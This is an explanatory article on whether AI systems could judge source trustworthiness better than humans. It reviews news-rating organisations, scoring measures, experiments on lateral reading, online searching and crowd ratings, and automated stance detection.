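# Could AI systems become better than humans at judging source trustworthiness?

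## What it means to judge a source, and how the judgment is scored

Judging a source means estimating how far a person, news outlet, website or document deserves belief on some subject. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing, because most of what they know about the wider world comes from other people's reports. Professionals used to do much of this judging in advance. *Credibility*, Rieh and Danielson's review of research from several fields, names editors, reviewers, publishers, news reporters and librarians as the people who historically maintained the quality of information. A great deal of material on the Web is published without going through them.

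AI systems now do part of the work of judging sources. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions and follow instructions. Search engines and chatbots use these models to write answers from web pages, which requires choosing which pages to believe. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) describes the models as curators of information for billions of users.

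Whether AI could judge sources better than people is several questions. Judging a source covers at least three different jobs, and "people" could mean anyone from a hurried reader to a panel of editors. "Better" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scoring rule and an answer key.

### Three jobs that look like one

Rating a source means giving an outlet a general mark for reliability, before looking at any particular article. Checking a claim means finding out whether one statement is true, whoever made it. Deciding between conflicting documents means working out which to believe when several texts contradict each other on a specific question. Someone who finds three web pages with three different maximum doses for a drug has to do the last of these. A rating of each site would help, but so would the date on each page and knowing that one page copied its figure from another.

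Studies often use one job as a stand-in for another. Fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post, so researchers who want to measure misinformation at scale rate whole websites and treat every link to a low-rated site as suspect. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), who built the largest merged list of such ratings at the time, acknowledge that using a site rating means assuming that everything on the site is equally good. The New York Times has a high rating, yet some of its coverage can be slanted while factually accurate, and poor sites often reprint sound stories from the Associated Press. A judge could rate outlets perfectly and still get individual stories wrong, so a good result for an AI system at one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others.

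A source's trustworthiness is how far it deserves belief, while its credibility is how far people do believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* similarly treats trustworthiness as a property and trust as an attitude, and describes a trustworthy party as both competent and willing to do what others rely on it to do. Trust is usually placed in someone to do a particular thing, so a national weather service may deserve full belief about tomorrow's rain but no particular belief about vaccines. Philosophers disagree about whether a trustworthy party also needs the right motive, such as goodwill. For a news site, competence and willingness seem enough, because a reader who wants facts loses little if the editors are accurate out of pride or fear of lawsuits.

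Rieh and Danielson describe credibility as a quality that people perceive in a source, which may or may not lead them to act on what they read. They cite a scheme by the behaviour scientist B. J. Fogg and colleagues that divides credibility by what it is based on: general assumptions (friends tell the truth, salespeople don't), reports from third parties, surface inspection, and first-hand experience. Surface inspection is the easiest to exploit, since someone running a hoax site can buy a respectable design.

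### How the rating organisations work

NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news sites, marks each site on nine pass-fail criteria that add up to 100 points. Under the April 2026 version of its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site earns 22 points for not publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level, and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. Correcting errors and separating news from opinion earn 12.5 points each, and honest headlines earn 10. The last 25 points are for transparency about owners, advertising, editors and writers. An analyst examines the site, asks its publisher for comment on any criterion it may fail, and drafts a written assessment, which a senior editor and both chief executives review before publication. NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 sources, according to its *News Reliability Ratings*.

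NewsGuard advises caution with sites that score below 60 points, and many researchers treat 60 as the border between reliable and unreliable. NewsGuard used to show a red mark below that line and a green one above it, but its *Note to Users* announced that readers would see the exact score instead. The border is crude, because a site could fail the two heaviest criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, and still count as reliable with exactly 60 points if it passed the other seven. In practice, such a site would probably also fail on corrections and score below 60, since NewsGuard fails sites that repeatedly leave significant falsehoods uncorrected.

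Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller operation founded by Dave Van Zandt, scores factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories. According to the site's *Methodology*, failed fact checks from the past five years make up 40% of the score, sourcing 25%, transparency 25% and one-sidedness 10%. An outlet with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6, in that order, gets 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which the site labels "Mixed". Its policy is that humans do all the evaluation and AI tools may help only with copyediting.

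It also publishes a separate credibility level, based on points that outlets earn for factual reporting, closeness to the political centre, traffic and having existed for ten years. Going by the points alone, a popular, centrist, long-established outlet with "Mixed" facts gets 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is "High Credibility". A small, new, left-wing or right-wing outlet with "High" facts gets 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, which is "Medium". This formula is defensible as advice to readers but not as a measure of accuracy, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to test a machine against it.

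Organisations that judge sources by very different methods still tend to agree, though to varying degrees. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings: NewsGuard's (8,178 domains), Media Bias/Fact Check's (3,216), those of Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news for bias and reliability (283), the Iffy index of unreliable sources (1,388), a compilation of published lists of problem sites (4,767), and the trust scores that eight professional fact-checkers gave to 60 sites. They converted every set to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each pair. All the correlations were positive, and those based on rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

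They then merged the sets. Because three of the six organisations had rated sites on more than one dimension, the result was 16 columns of scores for 11,520 domains. Most of the cells were empty, so they used a machine-learning method to predict each missing score from the scores other raters had given. They then reduced the 16 columns to a single number per site with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that accounts for the most variation. That number accounted for 68% of the variance. Reuters scored 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Infowars 0.05 and Natural News 0.00. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's scores because the company does not allow others to publish them, but including them changed little. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* later applied much the same idea to 24,000 domains.

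Lin and colleagues take the agreement among the six sets of ratings as a sign that the differences in quality may be real. That is hard to doubt at the extremes, but ranking Reuters above Natural News is an easy test for a person or a machine. The six sets are also not independent. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated low, and Media Bias/Fact Check relies on fact-checkers from the same international network that supplied the panel of eight. In the middle of the scale, the raters can disagree widely. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the eight fact-checkers.

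### Scoring a judge

*Rank correlation* asks whether two judges put the outlets in the same order. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). When there are no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of outlets and d is the difference between the two ranks that an outlet receives. If one judge ranks five outlets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

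Yang and Menczer used ρ to compare language models with the merged list because accuracy and similar measures require an arbitrary cut-off between good and bad outlets. That is a fair reason, but ρ ignores how high or low the scores are. A judge who ranked every outlet correctly but scored none above 30 out of 100 would have a perfect ρ while advising readers to trust none of them.

Once somebody draws a line between reliable and unreliable outlets, other measures become available. *Accuracy* is the share of outlets that the judge puts on the correct side. *F1* focuses on one class, say the unreliable outlets, and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged outlets that are unreliable) and recall (the share of unreliable outlets that the judge flags), so it is low if either is low. *Discernment* is the ability to tell reliable from unreliable items, as distinct from a general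 tendency to believe or to doubt. A simple way to compute it is to subtract the share of unreliable items that the judge accepts from the share of reliable items that the judge accepts.

Suppose two judges rate the same 50 reliable and 50 unreliable outlets. The strict judge rates 33 of the reliable outlets and 47 of the unreliable ones correctly, while the lenient judge is right about 47 of the reliable outlets and 33 of the unreliable ones.

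| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable outlets accepted | 33 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Unreliable outlets rejected | 47 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for spotting unreliable outlets | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| F1 for spotting reliable outlets | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Discernment | 66 − 6 = 60 points | 94 − 34 = 60 points |

These judges get the same accuracy and discernment scores, and which one gets the higher F1 score depends on the class the researcher chose as positive. The strict judge rejects 17 honest outlets and accepts 3 bad ones. This is a skepticism bias, a tendency to reject reliable items more often than one accepts unreliable ones. A search engine built on that judge would bury a third of the honest outlets. The lenient judge accepts 17 bad outlets. Which error is worse depends on the use, so an evaluation needs to report both error rates rather than a single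 score.

The mix of outlets also affects accuracy, and the even split is a convenience for testing. If 95 of every 100 outlets a person meets are reliable, the strict judge's accuracy falls to about 67% and the lenient judge's rises to about 93%, although neither judge has changed. Discernment stays at 60 points for both. A judge that may decline to answer can also score very well by rating only famous outlets, so its score should be reported with its share of refusals.

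### Which humans?

The weakest human baseline for an AI system is a single lay reader judging a page alone. This is also the most relevant baseline for many purposes, because a chatbot replaces that reader's judgment.

A crowd is harder to beat than one person because averaging many people's judgments cancels individual mistakes. If the crowd has equal numbers from left and right, much of the partisan error cancels too. AllSides, which rates the political lean of news outlets (not their reliability), runs surveys in which people across the political spectrum judge articles without knowing who published them, so that an outlet's reputation cannot influence their answers. Averaging cannot remove an error that most of the crowd shares.

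AI systems can also be compared with professional fact-checkers, who can use a search engine to leave the page and find out who is behind it, a habit known as lateral reading. The International Fact-Checking Network (2026), whose members sign a common code of principles, received responses to its latest survey from 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5% of its signatories. Fetzer (2023) reports that Penn State researchers compared four fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and found that they generally agreed about which claims were true. Comparing fact-checkers with an AI system is fair only if both can search or neither can.

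The strongest human competition for an AI system is an expert panel. At Ad Fontes Media, at least three trained analysts, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning, score each article. According to *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, by Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, the company averages the scores if they fall within eight points of each other. If they don't, the analysts debate them, and a second panel is available if needed. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, by Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), says that assessing one news source takes months, from training the annotators to the final score, by which point the outlet may have changed. Ad Fontes had about 94,600 human-rated articles and episodes by July 2026, after seven years of work, while its own machine-learning model rates about 150,000 articles a day. An AI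 system that only matched the panel would still be very useful because of its scale, but that would not show that it judges better than people do.

### The answer-key problem

Nearly all tests of AI on source ratings use human ratings as the answer key. Yang and Menczer, for instance, took 7,523 sites from the merged list and measured how closely each model's scores followed it. This design can show that a machine matches the raters but not that it surpasses them, because every disagreement with the raters counts as an error, even when the machine is right.

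Suppose the raters' scores correlate at 0.8 with how reliable the outlets really are. When tested against the raters' scores, a machine that rated every outlet's reliability perfectly would get only 0.8, while one that copied the raters' scores, mistakes included, would get 1.0.

Ad Fontes is an example of the ceiling. Otero and colleagues report that their model's scores differ from the human scores by about four points on average, on a 64-point reliability scale, while the standard deviation between human analysts is about three. The two measures are slightly different (a standard deviation of three corresponds to an average gap of roughly 2.4 points if the scores follow a bell curve), but the model is already close to the range where the analysts differ among themselves. A gap smaller than that might only mean that the model imitates particular analysts better. A researcher could still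 show that a machine predicts a panel's average better than a typical member of the panel does, but that would not show that the machine is better than the panel, because the panel's average is the standard.

Merging more raters dilutes the quirks of any one organisation, but Lin and colleagues concede that a bias shared by all the raters would carry over into their merged list. Critics on the American right say that there is such a bias. As of July 2026, Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* counts 1,231 right-leaning sources with a low credibility rating and 527 left-leaning ones. The organisation attributes the gap to the many right-leaning sites that users submit and to networks of sites imitating local news. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated NewsGuard, whose critics said its ratings served to justify boycotts of conservative outlets. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling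 the agency's demand for documents unconstitutional, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the agency had closed the investigation after three advertising groups agreed not to collude in using such ratings. A judge then refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, and its appeal has reached the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The lawsuit does not bear on whether the ratings are accurate, but people who reject NewsGuard's scores are unlikely to accept a machine's agreement with those scores as proof of good judgment.

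To show that a machine judges sources better than human raters, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from raters. One candidate is whether the judge distrusted stories that their publishers later corrected or retracted. But honest outlets correct themselves and hoax sites don't, so a simple count of corrections would rank a careful newspaper below a site that never admits an error. NewsGuard treats at least one published correction a year as evidence of good practice, and Media Bias/Fact Check counts only the errors that an outlet leaves uncorrected. At best, the method can compare stories within outlets that correct their errors, and it misses every error that nobody caught.

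Claims that later events settle make a cleaner answer key, because no rater has to decide the outcome. Media Bias/Fact Check already uses this approach for polling firms, basing 70% of a firm's bias score on how far its past results leaned to one side of the actual election outcomes. Elections, company earnings and weather have results on a known date, but most disputed statements in the news never do, and a judge who is good at picking pollsters may be poor at picking health sites. A language model trained after an event may simply reproduce the result from its training data, so a fair test has to use events later than that data, and the testers have to wait for them.

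Researchers can also construct the task themselves. They might invent a company, write four reports that disagree about its founding year, and decide in advance which report rests on the company's own records. The right answer is then certain, and they can vary one feature at a time, such as the date, the author's expertise, or how many documents repeat the same error. These tasks are less realistic, though. The researchers choose which cues mark a document as trustworthy, so the score partly measures agreement with their idea of a good cue. An invented outlet has no track record for a skilled fact-checker to look up. Test documents also stay the same, while people who run deceptive sites change them once they learn what gets past the judge.

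## Experiments on how people judge sources

People who run deceptive websites have had years to learn what human readers trust. A sober logo, a list of references and a .org address are easy to add, and many readers take them as signs of reliability. To find out who is not misled by them, Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people judge live websites: ten historians with doctorates who taught at colleges or universities, ten fact-checkers at well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, and 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford University. Participants thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens, and they could click on anything, open new tabs and search.

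### Two organisations of paediatricians

For the main task, participants read two articles about school bullying, one on the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics and one on that of the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy has 64,000 members and publishes the leading journal in its field. The College broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500 members and publishes no journal. The College's article advised schools not to build anti-bullying programmes around any particular group of students. It had an abstract, a reference list and a doctor's byline, and a reader glancing at the site could take the College for a neutral medical body.

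Participants had up to five minutes per site and then had to say which was more reliable. Wineburg and McGrew gave two points for a specific, correct description of a site, one for a vague description, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as treating the two organisations as equals.

| | Fact-checkers (10) | Historians (10) | Students (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the College | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
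| Average score on the Academy | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Which site is more reliable? | All chose the Academy | Five would not commit themselves | 15 chose the College, 5 the Academy |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds (two never left) | 100 seconds (nine never left) |

The fact-checkers spent the least time on the article but learned the most about its publisher. One of them reached his verdict in under two minutes. He looked at the College's page for eight seconds, then searched Google for the organisation's name. He learned from its Wikipedia entry that the group had formed in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples, and found links there to a Boston Globe story and to critical reports by two civil rights organisations. When he returned to the article more than a minute later, he noticed its advice that schools should single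 out no group, and recognised this as a common code for children likely to be bullied, such as gay students.

In lateral reading, a reader glances at an unfamiliar page, leaves it to search for who is behind it, and returns to the text only after finding out. The name refers to the new tabs the reader opens along the top of the browser instead of moving down the page. The fact-checkers also looked over the search results before choosing one, a habit the researchers call click restraint.

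Most historians and students stayed on the site and looked for signs of quality. Seven of the ten historians approved of the College's references, although the ten references included two Yahoo News blogs and an entry from an online dictionary. One historian judged the article fairly reliable because a doctor had signed it and, she believed, the College's experts had reviewed it. Students mentioned the font, the bullet points and the lack of advertisements, and one thought that .org might mean a government subsidy. But two historians left the page within half a minute, looked into the organisation and worked out its agenda, so the habit of leaving a page to check who is behind it seems to matter more than being a historian.

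A second task gave similar results. The site minimumwage.com describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which claims to sponsor nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both, and neither site mentions the firm. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm or its owner, taking 3 minutes 25 seconds on average. Six historians did so in an average of 6 minutes, and 40% of the students did so in an average of 7. Some historians searched, but badly. One typed the site's name as ordinary words and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

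The samples were small, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. Wineburg described the group as "the opposite of a random sample" in Stanford University's *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*, because the researchers had picked people they expected to do well. The fact-checkers were also younger than the historians (34 against 47 on average) and did most of their work on a screen. Both tasks involved a site with a misleading front, so suspicion always helped. Nobody measured how often the fact-checkers would dismiss an honest but obscure site.

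Lateral reading also depends on other people's judgments. The reader checks what sources they already trust say about a page's owner, which is easier than judging the page's reliability directly. That works only if somebody has written about the owner and the reader trusts the right people to begin with. *Influence of Political Orientation on Civic Online Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 conference paper, suggests that the second condition matters. After a college course that taught lateral reading, students who called themselves liberal or unaffiliated used Wikipedia more, while conservatives responded differently.

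### Teaching people to leave the page

Leaving a page to check its source, known as lateral reading, is a simple habit that should be teachable, and many researchers have tried to teach it. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) covers 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess the credibility of sources, with lateral reading as one of four approaches.

Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021, *Lateral reading*) added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course at an American state university. Students watched videos, judged nutrition websites themselves, and then saw a recording of a researcher checking the same sites. To see whether the skill would carry over to other topics, the researchers tested students on social and political issues before and after the modules. In one question, students judged whether a site that rejects the scientific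 consensus on climate change was a trustworthy source about global warming, and were told they could open a new tab.

Before the modules, 3 of the 87 students consulted another site for that question. Afterwards 67 did, and average scores on the whole test rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The published statistics imply that the average gain was about 1.25 standard deviations of the students' individual gains, which is very large for a teaching experiment. However, the study had no control group and took place within a five-week course. The students also learned to leave the page much more readily than they learned to use what they found, since 31 of the 67 who left still judged the site credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

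The Digital Polarization Initiative, a programme at eleven American colleges and universities, was tested with a stronger design at one campus. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students who took the programme as part of a civics course with 94 whose sections had the usual lessons from the same four instructors. The programme took six class sessions and three homework assignments. Students then judged four items, such as a photograph or a news story, and could earn up to 4 points for each, with full marks only for searching elsewhere and reaching the right conclusion. Distrusting every item would not earn full marks, because some were accurate, including a news story headlined "School District Arms Students with Rocks".

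Both groups averaged about 1.2 before the programme. Afterwards the taught students averaged 2.22 and the others 1.15. The odds of a taught student reaching a higher score on an item were 5.66 times those for the others (95% confidence interval 2.34 to 13.68). But the taught students earned full marks on only about one item in four. The final test came about two weeks after the last lesson, and Brodsky and colleagues left open whether the improvement would last.

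Larger trials have since found much smaller effects. Martini, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, tested 2,288 students in northern Italian classrooms. Some classes watched a 20-minute video on lateral reading and click restraint before rating real Instagram posts about science, while others rated the posts first. The video produced no significant gain in accuracy overall, although a small subset of students did read laterally and were more accurate as a result. A different video, which warned about manipulative tactics, made students more distrustful in general, even of scientifically sound posts. Martini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with high school students by Wineburg's group that found an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, and suggest that distractions in ordinary classrooms explain part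 of the difference.

*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (Nygren and Efimova, 2025) reports that lessons tested in five school subjects in Sweden had no long-term effect. The university's own account of the study, *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (Bäckström, 2025), concludes that isolated interventions are not enough. Students who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking rated both true and false news as less reliable. Students' confidence in their own ability to criticise sources had no predictive value.

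The best recent test of lateral reading among adults is *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 people in Germany. One group learned to investigate outlets by lateral reading, and another learned to check specific claims by searching. Both groups improved slightly at telling reliable from unreliable items, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later every group had improved, including the control group, and the differences between groups were no longer distinguishable from noise. Lateral reading mostly lowered trust in bad sources, while searching for claims raised trust in good ones. The results suggest that a short lesson leaves most people judging sources about as well as they would have anyway, but they don't show that lateral reading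 fails when people do it.

### When searching makes things worse

Public campaigns often give the simpler advice to search online for any story that looks doubtful. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested that advice in five experiments with Americans. Participants judged popular news articles, mostly within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles at the same time, and the researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. Two experiments compared people who were told to search with people who weren't. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

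The table gives the change that searching produced, in percentage points, in the share of judgments that called a story true.

| Experiment | False or misleading stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| Same people before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Same people before and after, articles 3 to 6 months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
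| Same people before and after, Covid-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching raised belief in false stories in every experiment, by around a fifth in relative terms in the first four. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false story called it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one then rejected it.

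Where the researchers compared separate groups, searching raised belief in true stories slightly more than belief in false ones, so the ability to tell them apart did not suffer. That ability did suffer in the three experiments where people had already committed to an answer. Together, the results suggest that searching makes people readier to believe whatever they have just read, more than it makes them worse judges.

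Searching also made people distinguish less between good and bad outlets. In the first experiment, searching raised belief in true stories by 10.5 points when they came from low-quality outlets and by 4.5 points when they came from mainstream ones. This may be because readers already believe a familiar newspaper, whereas a story from an obscure site becomes much more believable when they find similar coverage elsewhere.

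Aslett and colleagues explain the effect on false stories by data voids, which are topics or phrases for which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. Reputable outlets often ignore a false story, fact-checks take days or weeks to appear if they appear at all, and low-quality sites copy from each other. A reader who searches then finds several sites that appear to agree. To test this, they had participants in the last experiment install a browser extension that recorded the top ten Google results. Among people who searched for a false story, 38% were shown at least one site that NewsGuard scored under 60, compared with 15% for a true story. Belief in false stories rose among those who saw such results, but not among those who saw only highly rated sites.

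The quality of the results depended heavily on the search terms. When people pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable site, against 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used that phrase, 63% produced an unreliable result, while none of those that mentioned famine without "engineered" did. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste the headline. But pasted headlines and addresses made up only about 9% of all searches, so most of the unreliable results must have come from other wordings. The researchers also did not randomly assign the quality of the results, so the evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

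Searching online can also make people trust misinformation less. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, and their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos, and by the time people search, there may be plenty of good material about a famous falsehood but none about an obscure one.

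These findings are consistent with Wineburg and McGrew's. Their fact-checkers searched for the organisation's name and chose carefully among the results, whereas someone who pastes in a headline is searching with the publisher's own words. Both are ways of looking something up, but they can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Headlines, doubt and style

In most experiments on belief in news, participants rate the accuracy of true and false headlines without being able to search for more information. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 research articles of this kind, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and 298 of the 303 separate results were in the same direction.

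Participants were also better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, a skepticism bias of 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay argue that this bias matters more than its size suggests. People see far more true news than false, so doubting true news may harm the accuracy of their beliefs more than believing false news does. Whether a headline suited participants' politics affected the bias but not their ability to tell true news from false. The bias was 0.58 for headlines that suited the other side and −0.20, which is not distinguishable from zero, for headlines that suited their own.

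Showing the publisher's name made no significant difference to discernment or skepticism, even though the name was the only information about the source that these experiments provided. This result is not conclusive, because it comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

The skepticism bias may also partly reflect how researchers chose the stories. Most took their false headlines from fact-checking sites. Three papers instead collected fresh headlines automatically and had participants rate them soon after publication. Their 10,170 participants, all American, were worse at telling true from false and erred towards belief. Fresh headlines are closer to what people see in a news feed, so credulity may be the more common mistake there. Asking people to rate accuracy may also make them more careful than usual. The safest conclusion is that lay readers do much better than chance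 and that the direction of their errors depends on the material.

Clumsy prose used to be a useful warning about an unfamiliar source. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on short news texts, most of which were written by six language models. Participants used one slider to say whether a person or a machine had written the text, and another to say whether the news was genuine. They could not reliably distinguish machine text from human text, and their ratings of the two differed by a negligible 0.04 standard deviations. Text from small models that anyone can download was as hard to tell from human text as text from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the set.

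About 98% of the texts in the paper came from machines, which leaves few human ones for comparison. The paper also gives five judgments per person as the minimum, but its totals of 2,318 judgments and 1,054 people work out to about two each. Until somebody explains that conflict, its finer findings, such as a decline in accuracy after about 30 texts, deserve little weight. The main result is easier to accept because it agrees with earlier controlled experiments that Loth and colleagues cite, and language models have improved since those experiments. Machine-written news is not necessarily false, but now that anyone can produce competent news prose in seconds, such prose is no longer evidence that a newsroom vouches for it.

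### Averaging many readers

A group of ordinary readers can judge sources far better than its individual members do. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* describes two surveys in which the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 1,010 and 970 Americans how much they trusted 60 outlets. About a third were mainstream, and the rest were hyperpartisan sites, such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, or sites that publish fabricated stories. Democrats trusted mainstream outlets more than Republicans did, giving them an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5 in one survey, compared with 2.3 from Republicans. But both gave the hyperpartisan sites 1.8, and the sites with fabricated stories got 1.7 from Republicans and 1.9 from Democrats.

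When Pennycook and Rand gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. With one exception, the public trusted every mainstream outlet more than every hyperpartisan or fake one. The high correlation partly reflects the choice of outlets, since household names are easy to tell from hoax sites. The surveys provide much less evidence about whether a crowd could rank two respectable newspapers.

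The crowd did much worse when Pennycook and Rand counted only the ratings of people who knew the outlet. According to Rand, most people who have heard of a fake news site like it, while people who have never heard of it distrust it, usually rightly. In 2018 Facebook planned to count only the ratings of readers who were familiar with an outlet, which would have discarded the most useful ones. But the crowd judges quality by fame, so a careful new publication gets the same low ratings as a hoax site.

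Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) raised that objection themselves in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* and had people rate individual articles instead. Three professional fact-checkers spent up to half an hour researching each of 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had picked out as candidates for checking. The lay raters, 1,128 Americans, judged the articles from the headline and opening sentence, taking about 36 seconds for each. Half of them also saw the publisher's name.

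The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When lay readers could see the publisher's name, the average rating from eight of them, balanced between the parties, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.62. Without the name, it took twelve readers to reach that level of agreement. With the name and 22 readers, the correlation was 0.66. Ten readers cost about 90 cents per article. Choosing readers who knew more about politics, or who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, roughly halved the number needed but did not raise the maximum correlation.

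Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, which slightly favours the crowd because an average is a steadier target than any one fact-checker. If the three are interchangeable, a crowd that reaches a correlation of 0.66 with their average would reach about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, a little less than another fact-checker would. That is still a good result for people who spent half a minute on a headline. Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they did not, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was between 90% and 92% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and between 74% and 78% for the rest.

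The Stanford students' judgments are an example of correlated error, the shared mistakes that averaging cannot remove. Fifteen of them preferred the breakaway College and five preferred the Academy, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong site. Adding a thousand more students with the same habits would probably not have changed the result.

### From the lone reader to the professional

No experiment has put all these judges through the same task, so comparing them means combining studies that used different material. Performance at the lower end varies a good deal. Among the 42,074 people whose individual ratings Pfänder and Altay had, about 80% rated true news above false news on average, and the other fifth did no better than guessing. Aslett and colleagues' percentages imply that, before any search, people judged a false story true about a third of the time. *An exploratory analysis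 of how civic online reasoning develops during college*, a 2026 conference paper, found that 70% of the students it studied at a large public university began at the lowest level of skill in judging online sources. They improved over three years of college, which is more than most short lessons achieved.

How much professionals outperform other people at judging sources depends on the question. The question of who runs a website has a factual answer, and the ten fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study found it every time, within minutes. To compete with them on this task, an AI system would need to search well and recognise front organisations, but it would not need better overall judgment than theirs.

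Professionals often disagree about how accurate an article is. The three fact-checkers in Allen and colleagues' experiment all gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49% of the articles, and on 9% they gave three different ones. Their ratings correlated at 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the others. Allen and colleagues cite comparisons between established fact-checking organisations that found correlations of 0.66 and as low as 0.47. Four experienced journalists who rated the same articles agreed with one another only slightly more than the fact-checkers did, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.62. But the journalists' average rating correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.81, so a small panel's average is considerably more consistent than one professional's rating. An AI system that correlated with one fact-checker at 0.62 would agree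 with that person about as well as a second fact-checker would.

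## Algorithms that score sources from links, agreement and provenance

Fact-checkers investigating who is behind an unfamiliar page find most of their evidence elsewhere on the web. A program can collect much of this evidence too, including what other texts say about a claim, how often a source agrees with other sources, and which sites link to it. It can also read the signed provenance records that some photographs and videos now carry. Researchers have built scoring methods on each kind of evidence. None of these methods needs a general-purpose chatbot, although recent versions often use a language model for one step.

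### Who supports the claim?

Stance detection automatically classifies whether a text supports, disputes or merely discusses a claim. To check a claim this way, a program searches for texts on the subject, labels the stance of each one, and combines the labels into a verdict. A text's stance can be hard to label. One headline in the Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, claimed that hundreds of Palestinians had fled floods in Gaza as Israel opened dams. The competition labelled one article as disputing the headline. That article opened with an Israeli statement denying that southern Israel has any dams, but it also reported that at least 80 families had left the flooded area. A program that read only the sentence about the families would label the article as supporting the headline.

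Fifty teams entered the Fake News Challenge, which used 75,385 pairs of a headline and an article. In *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018) reran the three best systems and found that the scoring rule overstated their ability. A system earned a quarter of a point for correctly judging whether the article and headline were related, and another three quarters for identifying the right stance if they were. Almost 73% of the pairs were unrelated, which is easy to detect, and in most of the others the article merely discussed the headline. A program that recognised every unrelated pair and labelled everything else "discuss" would have scored 0.833, while the winner scored 0.820.

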